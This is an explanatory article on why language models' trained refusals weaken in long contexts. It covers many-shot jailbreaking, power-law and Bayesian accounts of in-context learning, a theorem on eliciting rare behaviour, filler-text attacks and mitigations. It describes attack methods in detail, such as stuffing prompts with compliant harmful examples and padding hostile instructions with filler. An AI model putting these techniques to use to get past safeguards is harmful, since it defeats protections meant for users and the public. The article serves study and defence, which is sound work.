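# How safety-trained behavior in language models weakens as context grows

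## What a context window is and how safety training shapes behavior

Large language models are neural networks that produce text one small piece at a time. The companies that build them also train them to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon, and to follow certain values in their other answers. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) points out that researchers have mostly tested this safety training on short prompts. Meanwhile, the inputs that models accept have grown from about ten pages to thousands. Studies published since 2024 report that the trained behavior can weaken or become erratic deep into a long prompt, conversation, or run by an agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps).

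### Tokens and the window

Before a model receives any text, software splits it into tokens. A token is a common string of characters: often a whole short word, sometimes a fragment of a longer one, sometimes a punctuation mark. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages in *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

The context is all the text a model takes as input when it produces its next token. It includes the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the conversation, any documents, the output of any tools, and whatever the model has already written. The context window is the maximum size of the context, including the model's reply. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for developers, compares the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the far larger body of text the model learned from.

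A chat model does not retain earlier messages on its own. Each time the user writes, the software sends the model the whole conversation, including the model's previous replies, so the context usually grows with every exchange. However, Anthropic's software removes the model's private reasoning from earlier turns, and some chat interfaces drop the oldest messages once the window is full. Long sessions also often use compaction, which replaces earlier context with a shorter summary.

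In June 2023, the standard version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo had a context window of 4,000 tokens. Claude 2 reached 100,000 a month later, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 2 million in May 2024, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout reached 10 million in April 2025. Epoch AI, a research institute that compiled these figures, estimated that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023. The main commercial models now have windows well below the record. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on the vendors' own pages, lists 1 million tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 models, and 1.05 million for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's developer page for an earlier model with the same total, gives limits of 922,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for output.

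A model that accepts a million tokens may not use them well. Anthropic warns that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count rises, which it calls "context rot". Epoch AI used two long-context benchmarks to estimate the longest input at which each model still reaches 80% accuracy. That length was about 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is most of its window, and about 460 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a window of 10 million.

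### How a new token draws on earlier ones

The part of the network that carries information from earlier text to the current position is attention. In each layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position with the keys of the tokens up to that point, and a close match gives a high score. It then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

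w_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

Here q is the query at the current position, k_i is the key of token i, d is the length of these lists, and the sum in the denominator runs over all the tokens in view. The layer multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results. A model runs many such comparisons in parallel in each of its dozens of layers. After the last layer, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the context and repeats the process.

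An instruction at the top of a long prompt has to influence a later answer through the attention weights. These weights always sum to 1, so adding tokens divides the same total among more of them, including those of any safety rules stated early.

### How training produces a refusal

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes a huge amount of text from web pages, books and computer code, predicting the next token at each point. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights (billions of numbers, distinct from the attention weights above) to make the token that actually came next more probable. After pretraining alone, the model can continue almost any text. It may follow a harmful question with a harmful answer, a refusal or more questions, depending on how similar text tended to continue in its training data.

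In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues the same procedure on a much smaller set of example conversations with the replies it wants. Some of these pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, so the model becomes likely to follow such a request with the opening words of a refusal.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the highly graded replies more likely. The scoring system is often a second model trained on judgments, made by people or other models, of which of two replies is better. If harmful answers get low grades, the model being trained produces fewer of them. If needless refusals also get low grades, the model learns to distinguish requests it should refuse from those it should answer, at least for requests like those in the training set.

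A model can learn to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful requests. Some developers keep a model that has had no harmlessness training, which Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) call "helpful-only" in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* also measured a model at successive points in its training and found that both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning lowered the probability of a harmful answer when the prompt contained no examples of the model giving one.

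Safety training shifts the probabilities of a model's responses, but those probabilities depend on the context as well as the weights. The weights do not change while people use the model. So if a model tends to refuse a request that arrives alone but to grant it at the end of a long conversation, something in the context caused the difference.

### Trained dispositions and stated rules

Trained dispositions and stated rules can both keep a model from doing harm. A trained disposition is a tendency stored in the weights, such as declining to help with weapons. A stated rule is a constraint that a developer or user writes into the context, such as "ask before deleting".

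The disposition is present in every conversation and takes up no tokens, so neither a full window nor a careless summary can remove it. The rule exists only as a few tokens in the input. If the software drops those tokens or a summary leaves them out, the model no longer has the rule, and if it then deletes a file without asking, it has not overridden anything. Even while the rule remains in the window, it can affect what the model does only through attention.

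Stated rules and trained tendencies are not fully separate, since a model follows a stated rule only because it was trained to follow instructions. Still, the distinction affects what a failure means and what might fix it. A developer can repeat a stated rule just before the risky step, but can't move a trained tendency closer, such as the tendency to refuse weapons requests, because it has no position in the text.

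### Four quantities that grow together

The phrase "longer context" usually covers more tokens, more turns, more examples of some behavior in the context, and more distance between a rule and the point where it applies. In ordinary use all four increase together, so they are easy to conflate.

In a 40-turn chat with 50-token user messages and 200-token replies, the context holds about 10,000 tokens by the final reply, including 39 earlier replies that show how the assistant behaves. A single 100,000-token document followed by one question is ten times as long but has only one turn and no earlier replies. The table compares these contexts with two further variants, with a short safety rule in each.

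| Input | Tokens | Turns | Examples of the assistant's behavior | Tokens between rule and final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, rule at the start | 10,000 | 40 | 39 | 10,000 |
| Document, rule before it | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | 100,000 |
| Document, rule after it | 100,000 | 1 | 0 | under 100 |
| 400 question-and-answer pairs in one prompt, rule before them | 100,000 | 1 | 400 | 100,000 |

(The last row has the shape of many-shot jailbreaking, which fills a prompt with examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests.)

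If the model breaks the rule more often in the chat than after the document, neither raw length nor distance from the rule can be the explanation, since the chat is a tenth as long. The number of turns and the accumulated replies both remain possible. If a researcher tests only the chat and finds more violations at turn 40 than at turn 5, the result is compatible with every explanation on the list. After n turns, the chat contains roughly 250n tokens and n − 1 earlier replies, and the rule lies roughly 250n tokens back. These quantities all grow at a steady rate with each turn, so no statistical method can separate their effects, however many chats the researcher collects.

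The remedy is to vary one quantity and hold the others constant. Hadeliya and colleagues came close to this using padding, which is text added to lengthen a context without changing the task. They placed the same kind and amount of padding either before or after the task description, which changed the distance between the instruction and the model's response but kept the total length constant. This does not isolate the distance perfectly, because the text nearest the response also changes.

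Tasks can also get harder as inputs get longer. A question about a 300-page contract is often harder than a question about one page, for reasons unrelated to the context window. Chroma, a company that sells database software for AI applications, tried to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty by testing 18 models on tasks of constant complexity and varying only the input length. Performance still changed with length, though unevenly.

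### What the studies measure

The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. Another language model usually judges whether each response is a refusal. This judgment doesn't distinguish an agent that declines at once from one that first searches for information and sends several commands. Hadeliya and colleagues found that a small percentage of refusals were delayed in this way. Outside providers may also run their own filters, whose effects the researchers could not fully separate from the models' behavior.

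Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer under a given test, so it depends heavily on the test. Anil and colleagues identified successful attacks with a refusal classifier, which makes their measure close to one minus the refusal rate. Under a stricter test, an answer would count only if it was correct or useful to someone who meant harm.

For agents, task completion is the more informative measure. Hadeliya and colleagues used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools, in categories such as fraud and disinformation. Each task has a rubric for scoring harm from 0 to 1, which includes checks such as whether the agent used all the necessary tools in the right order. The benchmark also has benign tasks, so researchers can see whether an agent can still complete any task.

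The remaining measure, negative log-likelihood (NLL), requires a little arithmetic. Researchers choose a particular harmful answer in advance and compute the probability P that the model would produce it in the given context. The NLL is −ln P. An NLL of 2.3 corresponds to a probability of e^(−2.3), or about 10%, and an NLL of 6.9 to about 0.1%. Lower values mean that the harmful answer is more likely. Anil and colleagues averaged this over many questions and answers:

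NLL = E[−log P(a* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q*)]

Here q* is the final question and a* is its harmful answer, the other q's and a's are the n examples before them in the prompt, and E is the average.

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) can reveal changes in rare behavior that sampling would probably miss. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who draws 100 responses will almost certainly see no harmful ones. If the rate rises tenfold, to once in 1,000, the tester will still see none about nine times out of ten. But the NLL drops from 9.2 to 6.9, which is easy to detect. Computing it requires access to the model's probabilities, however, and Anil and colleagues left out Google DeepMind's models because they could not get that access.

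NLL is also a poor estimate of how often a model does harm. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers usually have high NLLs. A harmful answer of 200 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has an NLL of about 21. The chance of that exact wording is less than one in a billion, but many other harmful wordings may be just as likely. NLL is good for comparing the same set of answers across different contexts.

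### Fewer refusals and more harm

A lower refusal rate can make a model less safe, but not if the model has also lost the ability to carry out harmful tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues tested xAI's Grok 4 Fast, which has an advertised context window of 2 million tokens. Without padding, it refused about 80% of harmful tasks. With 200,000 tokens of random padding, the refusal rate fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about half the original rate according to its discussion of the results. By then, the model's score on benign tasks had dropped to zero, so although it refused less often, it could no longer carry out the harmful tasks either.

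Refusals can also rise as context grows, though this may not mean that the model has become more careful. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Its score on benign tasks fell from 80% to 40% over the same range, and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered the extra refusals. By contrast, the harm score of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.1 rose with up to 50,000 tokens of padding, and the researchers think a slight drop in refusals may account for it.

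## How examples in the prompt outweigh trained refusals

Many-shot jailbreaking can lead a model to answer questions it would refuse if asked alone. Each example (or shot) in the prompt pairs a harmful question with a compliant answer, and the attacker's real question comes last. Anil and colleagues named the method and did the founding study, which Anthropic announced in April 2024 and which appeared at NeurIPS that year. Other researchers had already tried a handful of examples, but using hundreds became practical only as context windows grew.

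The models in the study are now several generations old, but later researchers have built their explanations around its measurements.

### Results on the models of 2023

Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0 and varied the number of examples. Some of the test questions asked for help with misuse, such as deception or hateful content. Others were yes/no personality questions, where the "harmful" answer was the one that, for instance, a psychopath would give. Others were harmless questions, and the attack counted as a success if the model insulted the user.

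The attack did not work at all with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256, though not every time. On the deception questions, a prompt with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time. On the misuse questions, the share of harmful answers did not level off, even as prompts grew to nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions and the insults, the model adopted the unwanted behavior almost completely.

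On the personality questions, about 128 examples were enough to change the answers of all five models tested, which came from different developers: Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Llama 2's window of 4,096 tokens limited how many examples it could take. This is the broadest result in the study but the least directly relevant to harm, since agreeing with a psychopathic statement does not give anyone a dangerous capability.

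Some of the same team repeated the attack with separate code on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests. The attack succeeded more often against Claude 2.0 than any other jailbreak in that benchmark. But the plain version required access to the developer interface, because the ordinary chat products did not let users insert an invented conversation.

### The power law

To measure how the effect grows, Anil and colleagues used the NLL of a harmful answer (lower means more likely). On every task, it followed a power law in the number of examples n:

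E[−log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

K is the value that the NLL approaches as n grows without limit. C is how far the NLL is above K when there is one example, so a model that strongly favors refusing has a large C. The exponent α measures how fast the model learns from the examples, since each doubling of n divides the gap between the NLL and K by 2^α. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, and α is its steepness.

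In an invented case with C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, the NLL with one example is 10, so the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−10), or about 0.005%. The NLL halves each time the number of examples quadruples, so it falls to 2.5 at 16 examples (a probability of 8%) and 0.625 at 256 (54%). A model that follows this smooth curve can therefore look safe in a short test but comply more often than not in a long one.

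The percentages are only illustrative because the law describes an average of logarithms. Suppose a model gives the harmful answer to one question with probability 90% and to another with probability 0.01%. The average probability is 45%, but the two NLLs are about 0.1 and 9.2, and their average of about 4.7 corresponds to a probability of about 1%. A few questions that the model almost never answers harmfully can therefore raise the average NLL enough to make the model look much safer than it is.

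A positive K caps the converted probability at e^(−K), but this cap isn't necessarily a safety guarantee. For open-ended questions, the floor K may be high only because a long answer can be worded in many ways.

Safety fine-tuning mostly raised the curve's starting point and left its slope about the same, so an attack needed more examples to succeed but was still possible.

### Signs of ordinary in-context learning

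A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its context without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) gives the example of a prompt containing English words paired with their French translations, after which the model translates the next English word. Developers want this ability, and many applications rely on it.

Anil and colleagues suspected that many-shot jailbreaking relies on in-context learning, the same ability that lets a model learn a harmless task from examples in its prompt. They gave Claude 2.0 increasing numbers of examples from harmless tests of logic, trivia and common sense, and measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the target answers, which is lower when the model assigns those answers a higher probability. The NLL fell as the number of examples grew, following the same form of power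 law as in many-shot jailbreaking.

They then attacked models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. The larger models tended to have steeper slopes, so they needed fewer examples to reach a given probability of a harmful answer. On many tasks, larger models also learn faster from examples in context. If safety training had simply been weaker in the larger models, the curves would probably differ more in height than in slope. When the researchers changed the formatting of the dialogue instead of the model size, the height changed substantially and the slope hardly changed.

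Another experiment tested whether examples on one subject affect answers on another. The final question always came from the deception category, while the subject of the examples varied. When every example came from the discrimination category, the attack failed. When the examples came from all the categories except deception, it worked as well as the standard version. Most of the other categories showed the same pattern. The narrow and diverse prompts contained the same numbers of examples, so prompt length can't explain why the diverse ones worked.

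In-context learning is a good explanation for these results, but the shared power law is the weakest evidence for it, because many processes produce power laws. Anil and colleagues analyzed a simplified model of induction heads, which are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next. They found two mechanisms that both led to power laws, so the shape of the curve cannot be used to identify the mechanism. In some later experiments, harmless filler also raised compliance, which learning from harmful examples cannot explain by itself.

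If the explanation is right, the parts of the network that learn a harmful pattern from the prompt may also be the ones that learn a translation task or a house style, so a developer who suppressed them would make the model less useful.

### The context as evidence

Pretraining gives a reason to expect in-context learning. A web page with forty rude replies so far will probably have another, so a network can predict text better if its predictions depend on what kind of writer seems to have produced the text so far. Several researchers have described this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in light of evidence. They treat the context as evidence about what kind of writer is producing the text.

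Suppose there are only two kinds of speaker, one that complies with harmful requests and one that refuses. Before any examples, the odds strongly favor the refusing speaker, partly because of safety training. Each example of compliance is somewhat more probable if the speaker is the compliant kind. The ratio between the two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, L. If the examples are independent pieces of evidence, each one multiplies the odds by L:

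odds after n examples = prior odds × L^n

Suppose the prior odds of a compliant speaker are 1 to 1,000,000 and L is 1.2, so that each example is only 20% more probable from the compliant speaker. The odds are still about 1 to 160,000 after 10 examples, but they reach even after 76, because 1.2^76 is slightly more than a million. If safety training lowers the prior odds by another factor of a million, to 1 to 10^12, the model still reaches even odds after 152 examples. The number of examples required depends on the logarithm of the prior odds, so this millionfold improvement in the model's behavior on single questions only doubles that number.

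The account also explains the experiment with mixed subjects. Examples of discrimination fit a speaker who is merely prejudiced, and who might still refuse to help with fraud, at least as well as they fit a speaker who complies with everything. Examples from many categories rule out the speaker who is merely prejudiced.

The claim is that the network's output probabilities change roughly as they would if it contained an explicit list of speakers and calculated with Bayes' theorem. The network doesn't have to do either for the claim to be true.

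### A theorem about long enough prompts

Before the many-shot experiments, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) used the idea in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* to prove that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can bring out any behavior that training has made rare but not impossible.

They assign every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behavior, such as politeness. They then write the model's probability distribution over text, before any prompt, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

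P = w·P₋ + (1 − w)·P₊

The weight w can be tiny but must be above zero. P₋ must have an expected score no higher than some negative number γ, whatever text comes before. The two components must also be distinguishable. After any amount of text sampled from P₋, the expected value of log(P₋/P₊) for the next sentence from P₋ must exceed a positive constant β, meaning that the sentence is on average more probable under P₋ than under P₊.

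Given these assumptions, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the model's expected score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

(1/β) · (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The first term is the calculation from the previous section in different notation. With w at one in a million and β = log 1.2, log(1/w)/β comes to 76 sentences. The remaining terms give the additional sentences needed to move well beyond even odds, and with ε = 0.1 they bring the total to 96.

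The mixture itself assumes little, because any distribution can be split in two. The other conditions are much stronger. P₋ has to stay ill-behaved after every possible prompt, including one that contains a firm refusal. Distinguishability could also fail with suitable training. If a model had learned that many harmful examples come before a refusal, its well-behaved component would predict those examples about as well as the ill-behaved one, and they would provide little evidence for either component. The theorem therefore doesn't show that every possible safety-trained model is vulnerable, only that a robust one would have to violate at least one of these conditions.

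Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on the chat version of Llama 2 13B. They could not extract P₋ from the model, so they fine-tuned a copy to behave disagreeably and used that as a stand-in. As they gave the original model more sentences written by the copy, its output distribution converged on the copy's. Its behavior deteriorated after about three sentences, as they had predicted from their fitted values of w and β. That is far fewer than the 128 examples in Anil and colleagues' personality tests, probably because a whole disagreeable sentence is much stronger evidence about its writer than the single word "yes".

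The paper extends the theorem to some common protections. A protective instruction at the start of the context raises the length at which a harmful prompt is guaranteed to work, in proportion to the instruction's length. If the developer samples several replies and keeps the best-behaved one, that length increases only with the logarithm of the number of replies. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the user has to supply more text.

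Wolf and colleagues also estimated β to be about five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the chat model. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behavior rarer but also easier for a prompt to single out. The conjecture rests on the same fine-tuned stand-ins.

### Why the change is more gradual than the odds suggest

If each example is independent evidence, the probability of the compliant speaker rises sharply. With prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and a likelihood ratio of 1.2 per example, it is about 0.9% after 50 examples and 99% after 100. The power law of Anil and colleagues describes a much slower change. In the invented case above, the probability rises from 24% at 50 examples to 37% at 100 and 54% at 256.

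Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, converted the odds into a formula that they could fit to real models:

P(next example | n examples) = (p₊^(kn+1)·ρ₊ + p₋^(kn+1)·ρ₋) / (p₊^(kn)·ρ₊ + p₋^(kn)·ρ₋)

Here ρ₊ and ρ₋ are the prior probabilities of the two speakers, and p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities each speaker gives to an example like those in the prompt. The efficiency k allows for a model that learns more or less from each example than the ideal calculation would. The odds now grow by a factor of (p₊/p₋)^k with each example. A low k slows this growth, but the factor is the same for every example.

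They fitted this formula and three alternatives to seven instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The tests covered reasoning, personality and many-shot jailbreaking. The average error, as a fraction of the average probability, was 0.163 for the Bayesian formula and 0.168 for the power law. A logistic curve in the logarithm of n did slightly better, at 0.160. Most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian formula had a clearer advantage on small models that the researchers trained from scratch on artificial data, where it extrapolated best from the first 5% of each curve.

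Arora and colleagues conclude that the results are compatible with a Bayesian account but don't prove it, since other formulas fit equally well. Their test is also less demanding than it looks because they measured error in raw probabilities. On that scale, a formula can miss a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand and still show almost no error. Constant evidence and a power law differ most in that range, where much of the early danger also lies. Their fits suggest that instruction tuning lowers the prior for harmful behavior but doesn't prevent the model from relearning it from examples.

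Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, instead let each further example count for less:

log odds = b + g·n^(1−d)

The prior odds determine b, while g sets the strength of the evidence and d is a discount between 0 and 1. With d = 0, the evidence is independent and the formula reduces to the simple odds. The table compares that case with d = 0.5. Both columns start from prior odds of 1 to 1,000,000, and g is chosen so that they reach even odds at 76 examples.

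| Examples | Probability, no discount | Probability, d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006% | 0.015% |
| 25 | 0.01% | 0.3% |
| 50 | 0.9% | 7% |
| 76 | about 50% | about 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 89% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The discount makes the transition more gradual and a stronger prior more valuable. With prior odds of 1 to 10^12, the undiscounted model still reaches even odds at 152 examples, while the discounted one needs about 300. The size of the discount therefore affects how much protection a developer gains from a given improvement in training.

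A discount makes sense if the examples are not independent, because after fifty answers in the same voice, the next one adds little information about who is speaking. But Bigelow and colleagues introduced the discount because earlier studies had found power laws, rather than deriving it from a theory of how similar the examples were. Some of the agreement between their formula and those studies is therefore there by construction.

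They tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, using five sets of 1,000 yes/no personality questions and up to 128 examples. The probability of the target answer followed an S-shaped curve in n^(1−d), as the formula predicts. They also used activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the network's internal activations to push it toward or away from a behavior. Steering moved the curve left or right, much as changing the prior odds would. Predictions for data left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, and predictions of the number of examples needed to reach even odds correlated at 0.97 with the actual number.

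Those correlations are impressive, but the held-out data came from other steering strengths, not from longer prompts, so they do not show that a curve fitted on 20 examples would predict what happens at 500. The main experiments used a small model and yes/no answers, and the formula fits averages over many prompts better than individual results.

Discounted evidence still doesn't produce exactly the power law of Anil and colleagues. The two agree most closely when the log odds grow with the logarithm of n, as they roughly do when the discount is close to 1. The odds then grow as a power of n, and once the harmful answer is likely, its NLL falls as a power of n too. The logistic curve that fitted best in the comparison by Arora and colleagues has this form. Averaging may also contribute, because if different questions reach even odds at different numbers of examples, their average rises more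 gradually than any one of them.

The theorem still holds with a discount of this kind. Wolf and colleagues show that they can relax the distinguishability assumption to let the evidence from each new sentence shrink toward zero as a power law. If the evidence from the nth example is proportional to 1/n or shrinks more slowly, the total grows without limit and eventually overcomes any prior. But if it is proportional to 1/n², the total can never exceed about 1.6 times the evidence from the first example, and a strong enough trained refusal would withstand a prompt of any length.

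### Learning from examples as temporary training

Another explanation is that the examples act like fine-tuning. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) argues that harmful examples change a model's activations in roughly the way that training on them would, except that the effect lasts only as long as the prompt.

Researchers recorded the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the end of a fixed harmful question while increasing the number of examples before it. With one example, the activations were close to those for other harmful requests. They moved steadily toward those for harmless requests with 2, 4 and 8 examples, and at 16 they lay entirely on the harmless side. This suggests that the examples weaken the internal signal that normally triggers a refusal.

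The mathematical part of the argument is less convincing. Chen and colleagues present it as a proof of equivalence, but it relies on a first-order approximation, which is accurate only for small changes. Their formula for the movement of the activations also averages the effects of the examples. An average of similar effects doesn't grow with the number of examples, so the formula explains why 16 examples have more effect than one only if the step size also grows. In their separate formula for the effective weights, changes do accumulate from token to token.

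The drift in activations is consistent with both this explanation and the Bayesian one. If examples change the odds that the speaker is compliant, the network must encode those odds somehow, and steering experiments by Bigelow and colleagues suggest that it encodes them as a direction in its activations.

The position of refusals in the prompt is a better test. In the simple odds calculation, one refusal counts about as much as one act of compliance, wherever it appears. In tests on the two open models and on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Chen and colleagues substantially reduced the attacks' success by adding one fixed example of a refusal after the final question. By contrast, when Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before a 205-shot prompt, success on the deception questions fell only from 61% to 54%. A written warning placed both before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%.

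The experiments used different models and text, so they don't isolate the effect of position. Still, a single refusal can offset a long run of compliant answers, which is hard to explain if the model weighs all examples equally. Either text near the end seems to count for more, or a clear refusal counts for much more than a typical compliant answer. Chen and colleagues favor the second explanation. They argue that safety training directs many different harmful requests toward the same narrow region of refusals, so one example of a refusal has an unusually strong and focused effect.

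### Models from 2025 and 2026

More recent models are still susceptible to harmful examples, though the public results show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) tested seven models that accept images as well as text, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5. In all seven, attack success rose with each increase in the number of harmful examples, and it also rose with the share of the examples that were harmful. The paper interprets this in Bayesian terms, where harmless examples are evidence for a well-behaved speaker. A steady rise could take attack success from 1% to 5% or from 10% to 90%, and only the second would make the attack a practical threat.

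The choice of measure matters here too. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) tested prompts with 0 to 256 examples on HarmBench and found problems with two common measures of success. One counts any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The other uses Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content, and can count text that the tested model has only copied from the prompt's examples, a particular risk when the prompt contains hundreds of harmful answers. Chen and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 as their main judge, so some of the successes they counted may have been copied text.

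The researchers who identified the problem switched to StrongREJECT, which measures how harmful a response is. The unmodified models' scores still rose with the number of examples, so repetition alone does not explain the effect. Models from which the researchers had pruned selected weights gave less harmful responses, which fits the idea that the examples bring out a capacity already stored in the weights.

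Broader tests show large differences between developers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) searched for universal jailbreaks, methods that succeed more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. It found many for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, or their previous versions, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These tests were not specific to many-shot prompts, so they don't show whether harmful examples still raise the probability of a harmful answer in the more resistant models. That probability could rise with the number of examples and still stay below the 75% threshold.

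A deployed system can also resist the attack even if the underlying model does not. In 2024, Anil and colleagues found that classifying or modifying a prompt before it reaches the model worked better than fine-tuning, and Anthropic had already put some mitigations in place when it announced the study. To find out whether the trained behavior itself has become more robust, researchers would need to turn off any such filters and measure the model's probabilities as the number of examples increases. Neither the study of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 nor the one by Chen and colleagues includes a model from the Claude family, in which the effect was first measured in detail.

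## What long contexts do when they contain nothing harmful

A prompt with hundreds of harmful examples is also very long, so many-shot jailbreaking might work partly because of the prompt's length. The simplest test is to replace the examples with harmless text of the same length and see whether the model still refuses a harmful request.

### Harmless filler in place of harmful examples

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, ran this test on six open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained an opening instruction, filler and one of 50 clearly harmful questions. They kept only questions that the models refused when asked directly. They repeated each test five times, with the filler in a different order each time, and GPT-4o judged whether the answers were harmful.

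Some of the filler was harmful question-answer pairs, as in the original attack. The rest was ordinary question-answer pairs, essays by the investor Paul Graham, or lorem ipsum, which is meaningless Latin-like placeholder text. The lorem ipsum appeared both as continuous prose and as questions and answers.

The table gives the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 70B, where the effect was largest. Without filler, it was about 3%.

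| Filler | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful question-answer pairs | 4% | 2% | 4% | 85% |
| Harmless question-answer pairs | 90% | 45% | 1% | 33% |
| Meaningless question-answer pairs | 61% | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Essays | 21% | 91% | 47% | 15% |
| Meaningless prose | 47% | 56% | 28% | 95% |

(The lengths for question-answer pairs are approximate, at about 250 tokens per pair.)

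Every kind of harmless filler made this model comply far more often at some length, and at 2,000 and 8,000 tokens all of them worked better than the harmful examples. At a few hundred tokens, however, one or two harmful pairs worked better than the same number of meaningless ones. In the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the harmful pairs used for the table never raised attack success above 10% with the same opening instruction. Other sets of harmful examples raised it to 33% at most, while essays raised it to 44%. Kim and colleagues write that harmless pairs did better than harmful ones in Llama models at every length, but in their own results for the 70B model, harmful pairs did better from 32,000 tokens up.

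Results varied more for the Qwen models. At 128,000 tokens, attack success for Qwen 2.5 7B was 87% with harmful pairs, 71% with harmless pairs and 10% with meaningless ones. With only 50 questions, a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, and reshuffling the filler does not reduce it.

Kim and colleagues conclude that context length matters more than the content or number of examples. Their best evidence comes from prompts with 128 harmful examples of varying length. Attack success for Llama 3.1 70B was 68% when the examples took up about 8,000 tokens, 4% at 32,000, and 88% at 128,000. The number of examples therefore doesn't determine the result, but the effect of length isn't simple either, since success fell and then rose as the examples got longer.

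### Two effects at different lengths

All the results in the table come from prompts that opened by giving the model a role without restrictions. Kim and colleagues also tried a neutral instruction to be helpful, but only with harmful examples. With that instruction, attack success stayed at or below 10% in all six models up to about 64,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens, it rose to 92% in Qwen 2.5 7B, 78% in Llama 3.1 70B and 22% in Qwen 2.5 14B, and stayed under 5% in the other three.

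This suggests two separate effects. The early peak depends on the hostile instruction and has little to do with long contexts. A single harmless question-answer pair of about 250 tokens raised attack success for Llama 3.1 70B from 3% to 83%. Perhaps the model had learned to recognize a hostile instruction followed directly by a harmful question, and almost any text between them made the pattern harder to recognize. Success then fell almost to zero as the filler grew, perhaps because the instruction was further from the question and lost its influence. Kim and colleagues instead link the fall to the general loss of performance on long inputs.

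The rise in attack success near 128,000 tokens hardly depends on the instruction. With harmful examples, the success rate for Llama 3.1 70B at that length was 78% under the neutral instruction, and 88% and 78% under two hostile ones. However, this is about the longest input these models accept, and nobody checked whether they could still do ordinary tasks at that length. The judge was also told to look mainly at whether the model had accepted or rejected the question, so a confused answer that neither refused nor helped could count as a successful attack.

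The study doesn't include a test of harmless filler under the neutral instruction, which would settle most of this. Without that test, the results show that harmless text can help a hostile instruction work, but not that harmless text weakens refusals by itself.

### Consequences for the in-context-learning explanation

In-context learning could still explain why harmless question-answer pairs raised compliance, because the pairs show an assistant that answers every question and a model could copy that pattern. Kim and colleagues similarly suggest that the model picks up a general tendency to respond whatever the content. But essays and placeholder prose also raised compliance, and they contain no assistant to copy.

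The relative size of the effects is also a problem for the Bayesian account. An assistant that explains how to commit fraud is better evidence of a compliant speaker than one that translates a sentence, so the harmful pairs should have had more effect than the harmless ones. At 2,000 tokens, however, they had far less. Repeated examples are another problem. After the first copy, further copies of one harmless pair should add little evidence about who is speaking, yet 32 copies of a single pair produced an average attack success of 68% in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 45% for 32 different pairs.

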